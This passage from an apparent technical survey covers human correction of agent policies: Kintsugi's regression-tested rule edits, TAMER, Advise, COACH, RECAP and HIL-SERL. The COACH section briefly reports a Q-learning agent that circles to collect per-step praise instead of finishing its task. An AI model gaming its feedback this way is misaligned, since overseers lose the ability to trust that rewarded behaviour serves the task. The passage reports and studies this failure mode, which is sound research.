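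Editing brought no significant gain in Forced Coordination. The editing group's average fell after the first round and recovered somewhat by the last. Paleja and colleagues compare this with human teams, which often get worse before they settle on a way of working, but some of the edits may have been bad. With ten people in each group, the study could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

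The starting policies may explain part of the difference between the kitchens, because a person editing a weaker tree has more room to improve it. When each policy played with the partners it had trained with, the tree scored 78 per cent as much as the neural network in Forced Coordination (315 against 403) but only 58 per cent as much in Optional Collaboration (171 against 295).

The neural network was the better partner overall. It significantly outscored the editing group in Forced Coordination, though not in Optional Collaboration. Editing can therefore improve a readable policy without making it as good as an unreadable neural network. No group in Optional Collaboration came near the 408 points that two simple scripted agents earned by sharing ingredients.

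People who knew decision trees well scored higher in Optional Collaboration. Ratings of the editing interface averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28, and ranged from good (above 75) to poor (below 35).

The only check on an edit was the next round of play. That is a fair test of whether the team earns more, and a person can undo a bad edit a few minutes later. But the score doesn't show whether the new tree fails in situations that the old one handled.

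### Target tests and regression tests

Software engineers have the same problem when they fix a bug, and they use two kinds of test. *FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that repair software, calls them target tests, which check that the reported problem is fixed, and regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. In one of its examples, a repair to an astronomy library had to pass 644 regression tests.

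*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents whose policies consist of written rules. At each step, the agent follows the highest-priority rule whose condition is true. The main test is ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating a potato and putting it in a cabinet.

A language model, GPT-5.5, writes the edits instead of a person. It reads records of the agent's attempts and proposes a change to the rules. A conventional program checks that the change has the correct form and then runs the tests, so whether it is accepted depends on an automated criterion. The language model is not used when the agent acts. Unlike the Mario agent, this agent also starts without a working policy, and the edits build one from scratch.

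Let T be the success rate on the target tests and P the success rate on the protected tests, which cover behaviour that must not get worse. The program accepts an edit only if

P_new ≥ P_old and T_new > T_old.

An edit that leaves T unchanged can still pass if it improves a secondary measure chosen in advance, such as the number of invalid actions. The protected behaviour must not get worse in either case. When an edit fails, the old rules stay in force and the program records the attempt.

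For example, suppose the agent stands in front of a closed cabinet, holding the right object, and keeps trying to put it inside. The proposed rule is to open the container if the agent is at its destination, is holding the object, and the container is closed. The target tests are deliveries to closed containers. The protected tests include fetching objects and delivering them to open containers or to places that don't open at all.

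Cao and colleagues also describe edits that were too broad. A rule to always open containers fixes the closed-cabinet failure, but it wastes steps and produces invalid actions elsewhere. A rule that applies whenever the agent holds something interferes with tasks that involve a lamp or two objects. The invented Mario patch makes the same kind of mistake, which the protected tests are meant to catch.

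### Kintsugi's results

The agent learned the household tasks in three rounds of editing:

| Round | Edits | New behaviour | Target games solved before | Target games solved after | Other games already solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Pick up objects and put them somewhere | 0 of 41 | 41 of 41 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Examine an object under a lamp | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 41 |
| 3 | 3 | Clean, heat and cool objects | 0 of 75 | 75 of 75 | 59 |

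Cao and colleagues report a regression of 0.0 percentage points in every round. The first-round result is weak evidence, because the agent had not yet solved anything that an edit could break. The later results are more informative, because the agent kept all 41 of its earlier successes in the second round and all 59 in the third. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the repair rate on the target games and the retention rate were both 100 per cent.

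The three groups of target games total 134, the complete set on which Cao and colleagues measure final performance. They therefore present the perfect score as a result for these games rather than as proof that the agent can handle any household task. The tasks also follow a few recurring patterns, which suits a rule-based policy.

The results give less evidence about whether the acceptance test catches harmful edits. Cao and colleagues give a full count of proposals for one run, in which a weaker language model, GPT-4o, wrote the edits. It proposed ten, and the program accepted them all. The first nine didn't change the number of games solved, and after the tenth the agent solved all 134. All ten edits may have been good, so this run can't show how well the test would stop a bad one.

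Experiments with simulated robot arms provide some evidence on that point. In one task, the arm has to fit two differently shaped nuts onto pegs. A rule to always begin with the square nut made the arm succeed from one starting arrangement but fail from another, so Cao and colleagues rejected it. They accepted a rule that chooses the order according to the scene. With this rule, the arm succeeded in all five arrangements the rule was meant to improve, and in four out of five on an older set, the same as before. With so few trials, though, even a serious regression could go unnoticed.

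### Deciding how much loss to allow

Kintsugi's rules always produce the same action in the same situation, so if the simulation also repeats exactly, it is reasonable to reject an edit for a single lost success. When chance affects the results, such a strict rule will reject many harmless edits. Mao and colleagues run each task three times and tolerate a small drop because their agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. They also test each edit on top of all those already accepted, a sensible precaution against conflicting patches.

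Small permitted losses can add up. If each edit may lower performance by one percentage point from the previous version, ten edits may lower it by ten points. Ringer and Tokic's program, which automatically removes branches from decision trees, therefore lets the average reward fall by only a fixed amount at each step and never below an absolute floor. If the reward starts at 100, the permitted drop is 5 and the floor is 80, a tree whose reward has fallen to 83 can lose only 3 more.

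An average can still hide the loss of something rare. Ringer and Tokic found that some branches the agent seldom uses are crucial for a high reward, and their test protects such a branch only if losing it lowers the average enough. Mao and colleagues met a related problem with a combined score, in which faster or tidier work could make up for less correct work. They therefore require correctness to pass separately. (A later section deals with a statistical test for a policy's overall performance.)

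### What a protected test would have done for Mario

Suppose the user in the invented game had chosen the 60 encounters with soft enemies under an open sky as the target set and the other 40 as the protected set. The broad patch would raise successes on the target set from 40 to 60 but lower successes on the protected set from 37 to 0, so the program would reject it. The narrower patch, which excludes spikes and low ceilings, would pass because it also reaches 60 on the target set and leaves the protected set at 37.

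This works only if someone includes spiked enemies in the protected set. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't certify behaviour outside the situations its tests cover. A user who didn't think of spikes when writing the patch may not think of them when choosing the tests either.

A patch makes the search for missing tests easier because its description specifies exactly where the agent's choices can change. Before applying the patch, a program could find states matching its description in recordings of the old policy and show the user a few of each kind. The invented game has only eight kinds. The developers would still need to run complete levels to find effects that appear after Mario has left those states.

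### Why Kintsugi needs readable rules

The acceptance test needs only two versions of a policy and a set of situations in which to run them, so it would work just as well for a neural network. Kintsugi needs readable rules for the steps before the test. When the agent fails at the closed cabinet, the record shows which rule chose the action and which conditions were true. The language model can then propose one new rule, and the program can reject it without running a game if it refers to a nonexistent condition or action. If the rule later causes trouble, a developer can remove it.

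A neural network has no explicit rule for closed cabinets that someone could rewrite, so repairs to neural driving policies take another approach. Editing rules also has limits, because Kintsugi receives the state as a list of objects and their relations and relies on existing skills to carry out the movements. In one set of trials, a simulated robot that had to open a cabinet door still succeeded at most twice in 20 tries after 38 attempts to edit the rules. The controller that moved the arm couldn't produce the necessary motion, and no change to the rules could fix that.

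## A robot taught by approval and disapproval with the COACH algorithm

Someone who can't rewrite a neural network can still watch the robot it controls and press "good" or "bad". A learning algorithm has to turn each press into a change in the network, and the right change depends on what the person meant. If a resident presses "good" as the delivery robot turns onto the service road, the press could be a reward that the robot should try to collect, evidence that the road is the right choice, or a sign that the robot is doing better than usual.

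*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduces COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm based on the last of these readings. The paper calls the person who gives the ratings the trainer.

### TAMER predicts the trainer's rating

An earlier algorithm, TAMER, treats the rating as a quantity to predict and maximise. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe an agent that learns to predict the rating for each action in each state and then takes the action with the highest prediction. After a rating h, the program moves its prediction H part of the way towards it:

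H ← H + α(h − H)

With a step size α of 0.2, a prediction of 2 and a rating of 4, the new prediction is 2.4. The agent doesn't add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone assume the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. If the trainer gives no rating, the prediction stays the same, since the trainer may have stopped watching.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game. Some programs that learned from the game's own score eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first 500. Most trainers stopped giving ratings by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent wouldn't get any better.

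Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, then tried to combine the trainer's fast start with the slower but greater improvement that ordinary reward can bring. They compared eight methods on Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. The agent received a reward of −1 for each time step and had a model of a trainer's earlier ratings. Whenever the agent chose an action, the best method added the predicted rating, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's value estimates, which were learned only from the reward. Over 500 episodes, this method collected the most reward of the eight, whether the ratings came from a typical trainer or the best one.

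The weight fell by 2 per cent after every episode, so after 100 episodes it was 13 per cent of its starting value. Knox and Stone wanted the trainer's influence to fade so that the reward would determine the final behaviour. Fading makes sense for speeding up learning, but it wouldn't help the residents in the courtyard. The reward doesn't include their wishes, so the robot would gradually go back to its old route.

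### Advise counts the ratings as evidence

Advise, an algorithm from 2013, doesn't convert ratings into rewards or values. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, assume that the trainer knows the right action and that each "right" or "wrong" label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

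C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 80 per cent and two give 94 per cent. The agent multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience. Suppose its experience gives a 90 per cent chance that the courtyard is the better route. The odds for the road are then 1 to 9 from experience and 16 to 1 from two "right" labels. Multiplied together, they are 16 to 9, a probability of 64 per cent.

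Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on very small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 and 0.45 on a scale where zero stands for learning without a teacher. The method of biasing action choices that had done best on Mountain Car scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher responded half the time and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise scored lower than that method in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25) and higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09). Advise also had the advantage of being given the teacher's reliability, which someone would have to estimate for a real person.

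A trainer might praise an action while the agent is bad at the task and criticise the same action once the agent can do better. Advise treats disagreement between labels as noise, so these two labels cancel out.

### People's ratings depend on how the agent has been behaving

To test whether people rate this way, MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward).

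Each person trained the dog for three rounds. The dog followed a script, and in the last round it always took the detour. The researchers compared the ratings for its first step in that round:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Behaviour in the last round | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24.0 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18.0 |

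People tended to reward the step if the dog had performed badly before and to punish the same step otherwise. Tiredness could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback over time, but it can't easily explain a change from punishment to reward.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a good model of human ratings because it also compares an action with the agent's current behaviour. The experiment supports this only roughly. If a dog always takes the detour, taking it again is no better or worse than its usual behaviour, so the advantage is zero. Yet people gave this dog clearly negative ratings, perhaps because they were annoyed that it had ignored their earlier ones. The advantage would also predict the lowest ratings after good behaviour, but the last two groups did not differ significantly.

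### How fading praise can undo a lesson

The advantage of a good action shrinks as the agent takes it more often. With the penalty for disturbing residents, the road's return is 10 higher than the courtyard's. The road's advantage is 9 if the robot takes it on one trip in ten, 5 at five trips in ten, 1 at nine in ten, and zero when the robot always takes it. A resident whose ratings follow the advantage therefore gives strong praise at first and almost none once the robot has learned to take the road.

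When praise weakens, a TAMER agent can wrongly lower its estimate of the action's value. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to move forward. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

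For example, suppose the agent predicts a rating of 4 for staying and 3.5 for moving forward. A single reward of 1 for staying is lower than predicted, so with a step size of 0.2 the prediction for staying falls to 4 + 0.2 × (1 − 4) = 3.4, which is below the prediction for moving forward. If the trainer had given no feedback, the 2009 version of TAMER would have made no change.

An agent that treats ratings as ordinary reward may also collect more by never finishing the task, if it gets praise for every good step. This happened when MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH and TAMER with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a grid with a goal and some cells to avoid. With +1 for each correct step, the Q-learning agent went round in circles to avoid ending the trial, while COACH and TAMER did well. When the ratings equalled the advantage instead, COACH did best. Q-learning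 still did badly after 100 episodes in 14 per cent of runs, and TAMER never improved in 29 per cent of runs.

Formulas produced all the ratings in this comparison, and the TAMER agent was simplified. Its update, as printed, adds each rating to a running total instead of correcting a prediction. Its failures are therefore weaker evidence against the original TAMER algorithm than the TurtleBot's mistake is.

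### The COACH update for two actions

COACH uses the rating f directly, in place of an estimated advantage, to change the policy's parameters θ:

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and α sets the step size. Praise moves the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(a|s), which makes the action more likely, and criticism moves them in the opposite direction. If f is zero, the parameters don't change.

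Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and one parameter, with π(a) = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of log π(a) is then 1 − π(a). At θ = 0 both actions have a probability of 0.50. If the agent takes a and the trainer presses "good", with α = 0.5 and f = +1, then

Δθ = 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.25,

so θ becomes 0.25 and π(a) rises to about 0.56. The same press has a different effect once the agent has a strong habit:

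| π(a) before | Trainer's rating | Change in θ | π(a) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Praises a | +0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | Criticises b | +0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | Praises a | +0.05 | 0.904 |
| 0.90 | Criticises a | −0.05 | 0.895 |
| 0.90 | Praises b | −0.45 | 0.85 |

This makes it slow to change a trained policy by criticising the action it prefers. If action a is the courtyard, which the delivery robot chooses nine times in ten, one "bad" barely affects the policy. The residents would have to criticise 22 courtyard trips in a row before the robot preferred the road. Praising a road trip has nine times as much effect per press, but the robot takes the road only once in ten trips.

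On the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that changes the preference for an action directly and responds faster. In the two-action example, this would mean Δθ = αf, and five criticisms would be enough.

### Five behaviours in under two minutes each

The TurtleBot chose one of five actions (forward, backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing) every 33 milliseconds. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the robot has chosen many more actions by the time a rating arrives. COACH therefore applies each rating to the action from six steps earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the actions before that.

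The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give ratings of +1, −1 and +4. Each rating also applied to the robot's earlier actions, with less weight for older ones. For +1 and −1, the weight halved with about every half second back in time. For +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so one press reinforced almost everything the robot had done in the session, including any mistakes.

The robot learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes including the time to check that it worked:

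- following the ball
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- backing away from a near ball and turning away from a distant one
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- driving to the cylinder

For the last behaviour, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. After the cylinder lessons for the back-and-forth task, it had forgotten part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course.

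The trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how the algorithm worked and adjusted the ratings accordingly. The researchers had also designed the image features around the colours of the two objects. Because the robot was learning new behaviours, the results don't show how well COACH corrects a finished policy. MacGlashan and colleagues do suggest that people could start with demonstrations and refine the resulting policy with ratings.

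### What the convergence proof requires

The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a mathematical result that, under certain conditions, its updates lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, although a very different one might be better. The ratings must on average equal the action's expected return Q(s, a) minus an amount that doesn't depend on the action. The advantage meets this condition because it subtracts the state's value. The agent must also gather its ratings while following its current policy.

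A trainer would have to know the policy's action probabilities and their long-term consequences to give such ratings exactly. In practice, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge, trainers estimate the policy by watching. The three values on the Wii controller are at best a crude version of the advantage, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a particular person will succeed.

Trainers may also base their feedback on something other than the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward for each step, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's intention, and the advantage. They agree that COACH should converge when the feedback is the advantage. When the feedback is the immediate reward, COACH can settle on the wrong policy because it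 doesn't discount later rewards.

In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. With a discount factor γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5 the agent should go right (10 against 9), but COACH compares the undiscounted totals, 14 and 10, and goes left. Shah and colleagues propose a version called E-COACH, which multiplies the update at step t by γ^t, and prove that it converges for all three kinds of feedback.

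It is unclear how much this flaw matters in practice, because Shah and colleagues cite evidence that people don't usually give immediate rewards. They say COACH also learns a poor policy under 1-or-0 feedback, but give no separate example. Their proof for E-COACH in this case adds up the ratings over an endless series of steps. If the task stops at a goal, an agent might collect more 1s by delaying, like the Q-learning agent that went in circles.

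### Deep COACH

The original COACH worked with a simple policy and hand-designed image features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended it to a neural network that controlled an agent in the video game Minecraft from pixels. Two of the researchers taught the agent to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 ratings. Most of the early ratings were criticism, and the trainers gave fewer ratings as the agent improved.

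The original COACH sometimes became "locked" into one action that no amount of feedback could change. The two-action example shows how this can happen, since one criticism changes θ by only 0.0005 when the action's probability is 0.999. Deep COACH counters this by pushing the action probabilities closer together during training. A few ratings can then change the preferred action, but presumably so can a few mistaken ones.

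Deep COACH also stores ratings and reuses them many times. During the patrol task, this occasionally made the agent forget what it had learned and cut across the middle of the room, though it almost always recovered after a few more updates. The program corrects for changes in the probability of the stored action, but not for changes in how the trainer would rate it. If people rate actions relative to the agent's current behaviour, early praise may be out of date by the time the program reuses it.

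### The other COACH, which takes directions

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar introduced a different algorithm called COACH in 2015, short for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans. The person says "more" or "less" instead of "good" or "bad". It suits actions that are quantities, such as speed or steering angle.

*Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (Wout, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) explains how COACH updates the policy. The person's signal h is +1 for "more" and −1 for "less", and the designers choose a fixed correction e. If e is 0.2 and a resident says "less" while the delivery robot is driving at 0.8 metres per second, the target becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 metres per second. The program then moves the policy's output towards this target.

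The size of each change depends on how consistent the person has been in similar states. A second model predicts the signal h, and the learning rate is the absolute value of this prediction plus a small constant. If residents keep saying "less", the prediction approaches −1 and the changes become larger. If they alternate between "more" and "less", the prediction approaches zero and the changes become smaller, so residents can fine-tune the speed.

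Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, used the method to teach a small real robot to drive round a track from camera images. In simulation, an agent that stored and reused corrections learned more from a simulated teacher that was wrong 20 per cent of the time than an agent without this memory learned from a teacher that made no mistakes.

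### The trainer is the only check

In the COACH algorithm that learns from approval, each rating changes the policy's parameters immediately. MacGlashan and colleagues regard the lack of separate training and testing phases as a benefit, because the trainer can see what still needs work and correct it. But it also means that there is no candidate policy to compare with a baseline and no acceptance test, so the trainer's observation is the only check.

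A trainer can judge only the situations that come up during the session. If residents spend an afternoon rating the robot's choice at the gate, they may not notice that it has become worse at kerbs. The TurtleBot study describes which behaviours the robot learned but gives no repair or retention rates. The trainer's silence is also hard to interpret, since it can mean satisfaction or inattention. Still, one person watching one robot has a reasonable chance of catching an obvious mistake within seconds, which isn't possible when ratings come from millions of chat users.

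Developers could add a check without giving up the quick response. The residents could train a copy of the policy on a spare robot while the original kept making deliveries. After the session, the developers could run both versions on the same 1,000 test trips before deciding whether to replace the original with the copy.

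## Physical Intelligence's robots, retrained on human takeovers

A person who takes over a robot's controls can show it what it should have done, whereas a trainer who presses "bad" leaves the robot to find that out. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose control models for robots, has combined takeovers with the robots' own practice to improve policies that make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. It announced its training method, RECAP, in November 2025 and presented a conference version of its paper in July 2026.

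### Why people should correct the robot's own mistakes

These policies first learned by imitating demonstrations, in which a person operated the robot's arms by remote control. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π\*0.6* (2025), explains why a robot trained this way often succeeds but is rarely reliable. The robot might put its gripper in a slightly wrong place, so that the scene no longer quite matches the demonstrations. It is then more likely to make another, larger mistake, and the errors compound.

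Suppose a task takes 100 decisions and the robot has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each one. If every mistake leads to failure, it completes the task 0.99^100 ≈ 37 per cent of the time. If it learns to recover from nine mistakes in ten, only one decision in a thousand causes failure, and it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. But demonstrations contain few recoveries, and imitating recordings of its own attempts would only teach the robot to repeat its mistakes. Someone has to show it a better action in the situations it gets into.

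In DAgger, a method from 2011, an expert supplies the right action for states that the learner has encountered, and the program adds these examples to the training data and retrains the policy (Wang, Ye and colleagues, *SimPT*, 2026). It is hard to specify the right movement for a robot arm without controlling the arm. In HG-DAgger, a later variant, a person watches the robot and decides when to take over and when to hand back control. Both methods train the policy to imitate the expert, without directly using information about whether the robot's own attempts succeed.

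### How RECAP turns attempts into training data

RECAP uses the robot's successes and failures. In the conference paper *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) start with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The model has already been trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. For each task, such as making espresso, the developers fine-tune a separate copy on demonstrations of that task, and this copy is the starting policy.

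Two-armed robots then attempt the task. In some attempts the policy works alone, and in others an expert operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes. Afterwards, people use a list of criteria, such as the quality of a fold, to mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

These marks determine the reward, which is -1 for every step except the last. The last step's reward is 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. Faster successes therefore have higher returns.

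A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts so far to predict the return from any point onwards. A prediction of −300 means that success is about 300 steps away. (In practice the program rescales these values to lie between −1 and 0.) The program estimates an action's advantage from how the prediction changes over the next N steps:

A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

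Here r is the reward, V is the value function and o_t is what the robot observes at step t. An action gets the label "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold that the developers choose for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The operator's actions during a takeover always get the positive label.

The policy then trains on all these actions, good and bad, with the label as extra text in its input. When the robot is working, the program always supplies the positive label. The label resembles the style weights of Sony's game agents, except that the developers keep it fixed. The retrained policy collects the attempts for the next round.

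### Which actions get the positive label

A robot making espresso has to pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, and fit it into the machine. Physical Intelligence mentions a failure in which the robot struggles to insert the portafilter because it had gripped it at the wrong angle. In this example of such an attempt, the numbers are invented: the robot takes 50 steps a second, the program looks one second ahead, and the threshold is zero.

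| Second | Who acts | What happens | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy | Reaches for the handle | −500 | −440 | +10 | Positive |
| 2 | Policy | Grips it at a bad angle | −440 | −640 | −250 | Negative |
| 3 | Policy | Carries it to the machine | −640 | −600 | −10 | Negative |
| 4 | Policy | Pushes, but it doesn't fit | −600 | −620 | −70 | Negative |
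| 5 | Person | Pulls it back and hesitates | −620 | −610 | −40 | Positive |
| 6 | Person | Grips it again at a good angle | −610 | −300 | +260 | Positive |
| 7 | Policy | Starts to slide it in | −300 | −245 | +5 | Positive |

In the second row, for example, the robot spends 50 steps and ends up 200 steps further from success, so the advantage is −50 − 200 = −250. The trouble becomes visible only in the fourth second, but the largest penalty goes to the grip that caused it. This works only if the value function has learned from other attempts that such a grip usually leads to trouble.

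In the third second, the robot carries the portafilter to the machine. This step is necessary, but it went slightly slower than the value function predicted, so it gets a negative label. With a threshold of −20, the label would be positive.

The person's hesitation in the fifth second has an advantage of −40. If the policy had acted this way, the label would be negative, but the rule for takeovers makes it positive.

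### What the labels can and can't teach

An example shows why it helps to train on bad actions too. Suppose the data contain 40 grips at a good angle and 60 at a bad one. The value function makes some errors, so it gives the positive label to 90 per cent of the good grips (36) and 10 per cent of the bad ones (6). A policy that imitated all the data would grip well 40 per cent of the time. With the positive label in its input, it would do so 86 per cent of the time (36/42).

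Training with the label can't teach the policy a grip that never occurs in the data. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robot competition, similarly describes how methods of this kind only shift probability towards good actions that the policy already produces. Takeovers can help most when the policy never produces the good action, because they add it to the data. If the policy gripped badly in all 90 of its recorded tries and a person gripped well in 10 others, the positive label would go to 9 bad grips and all 10 good ones. The policy would then grip well 10/19 of the time, or about 53 per cent.

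The rule treats whatever the operator does during a takeover as worth imitating, even a clumsy grip. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour and that a takeover can disrupt the robot's work. They could have used the estimated advantage for these actions as well, but chose to label them positive. In their view, takeovers help to fix large mistakes and find solutions the policy doesn't try by itself, while autonomous attempts remain important for learning from its own successes and failures.

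Other developers have kept the rule. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which applies RECAP's approach to humanoid robots in shops, all corrections get a positive label regardless of their estimated advantage. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) does the same in a comparison on data from a fleet of robots. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) also follows the rule in its version of RECAP, but in a separate imitation stage it keeps only corrections from attempts that ended in success. This removes takeovers that didn't rescue the attempt, though a hesitant correction in a successful attempt would still get through. (The next section covers experiments that measure how good takeovers are.)

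### Results on coffee, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. They mainly compared the final policy for each task with the starting policy, which had learned only from demonstrations.

| Task | Attempts collected | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 autonomous in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50 per cent, success above 90 per cent after the first round |
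| Diverse laundry | 450 autonomous, 287 with takeovers | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Espresso | 414 autonomous, 429 with takeovers | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Boxes | 600 autonomous and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled in the second round, about 90 per cent success at folding and at labelling |

The final success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except diverse laundry. In long runs, the robots also made espresso for 13 hours and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

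The announcement and the conference paper give different results for making espresso. According to the announcement, the success rate more than doubled, to over 90 per cent. That would mean the failure rate fell at least fivefold, from over 50 per cent to under 10, but the conference paper gives a reduction in failures of about twofold. The two figures may refer to different starting models. Both accounts show the exact rates only as bars in a chart.

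If failures only halved, for example from 20 to 10 per cent, the same number of attempts would produce an eighth more successes, so most of the gain in throughput would have to come from speed. The reward encourages speed directly because it subtracts 1 for every step.

Amin and colleagues also tested two other ways to train the policy for T-shirts and shorts on the same robot data. One was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other gave more weight to actions with a high advantage and little or none to the rest. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP and improved little, if at all, on the starting policy. The results support keeping bad actions in the data with a label, at least on this task.

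### Did the takeovers or the practice help?

The T-shirt result shows that practice alone can improve a policy, because the robots collected both rounds of data without human corrections. The improvement was mostly in speed, which is difficult for an operator to teach. Physical Intelligence notes that the quality of a correction depends on when the person takes over and how well they then move the robot.

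In another experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, beginning from a position in which the initial policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this entirely to data from autonomous attempts. However, their list of data for the experiment also includes 658 episodes with corrections, so takeovers may have contributed.

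Amin and colleagues also trained a version on only demonstrations and corrections, without the autonomous attempts. It did worse than the full method on T-shirts and shorts. It's unclear how well this supports the value of autonomous attempts, because the paper describes the data for that task as free of corrections and doesn't explain which corrections this version used. For espresso and boxes, there is no version without takeovers, so the paper can't show how much they contributed. Amin and colleagues say only that the balance between corrections and autonomous attempts depends on the task and that using both generally works best.

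Wang and colleagues reached a different result in simulation, where HG-DAgger, which only imitates the corrections, did better than RECAP, which also learns from the robot's own attempts. They compared the methods on seven two-armed tasks, using the same starting policies and the same collected attempts. A motion-planning program took the place of the human operator. When the policy failed, the simulator went back to a saved moment and the planner completed the task from there. Over 1,400 test attempts per method, the starting policies succeeded 67.3 per cent of the time, RECAP 76.5 per cent and HG-DAgger 82.1 per cent.

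Wang and colleagues suggest that RECAP's labels were unreliable because its value function overfitted the limited data and its predictions fluctuated. When they smoothed the predictions and used the value function to score only attempts it had not trained on, RECAP improved to 79.4 per cent. In a test with a real robot plugging in Ethernet cables, with human corrections, the same changes raised success from 18 to 24 of 25 scenarios.

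The planner is a more consistent teacher than most people, which favours imitation. The comparison also measured success but not speed, where RECAP made some of its largest gains, and it used Wang and colleagues' own implementation of RECAP. *RePO-VLA* (2026) also compared against a reproduction of RECAP because no official code was available at the time. Even so, Wang and colleagues' result suggests that a value function may not be worth training when there is little data and a good teacher.

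### HIL-SERL, where the reward judges the takeover

HIL-SERL, an earlier method, has no rule that treats takeovers as good. Luo, Xu and colleagues used it to teach robots short, precise tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The policy, a small network, learns the task with the help of 20 to 30 demonstrations, so the method teaches new skills rather than altering a finished policy.

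The robot practises while the program updates the policy. A person watches and can take over with a 3D mouse. An image classifier, trained beforehand on examples of success and failure, gives a reward only when the task is complete.

The program keeps two stores of data, one that starts with the demonstrations and one for the robot's practice. The policy's own actions go only into the practice store, while takeovers go into both. Each update draws half its examples from each store, so takeovers influence training out of proportion to their number. But a value network estimates how likely each action is to lead to the reward, and the policy moves towards actions with higher estimates, so it can learn better actions than the ones the person showed it.

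In 100 test trials per task, HIL-SERL succeeded every time on all 12 individual tasks. Most took between one hour and two and a half hours to train. On ten of them, Luo and colleagues also trained a policy with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. They report that it succeeded 54 per cent of the time on average. The average falls to 49.7 per cent with the other two tasks included, where the comparison policy learned only from demonstrations. The HIL-SERL policies also completed the tasks faster.

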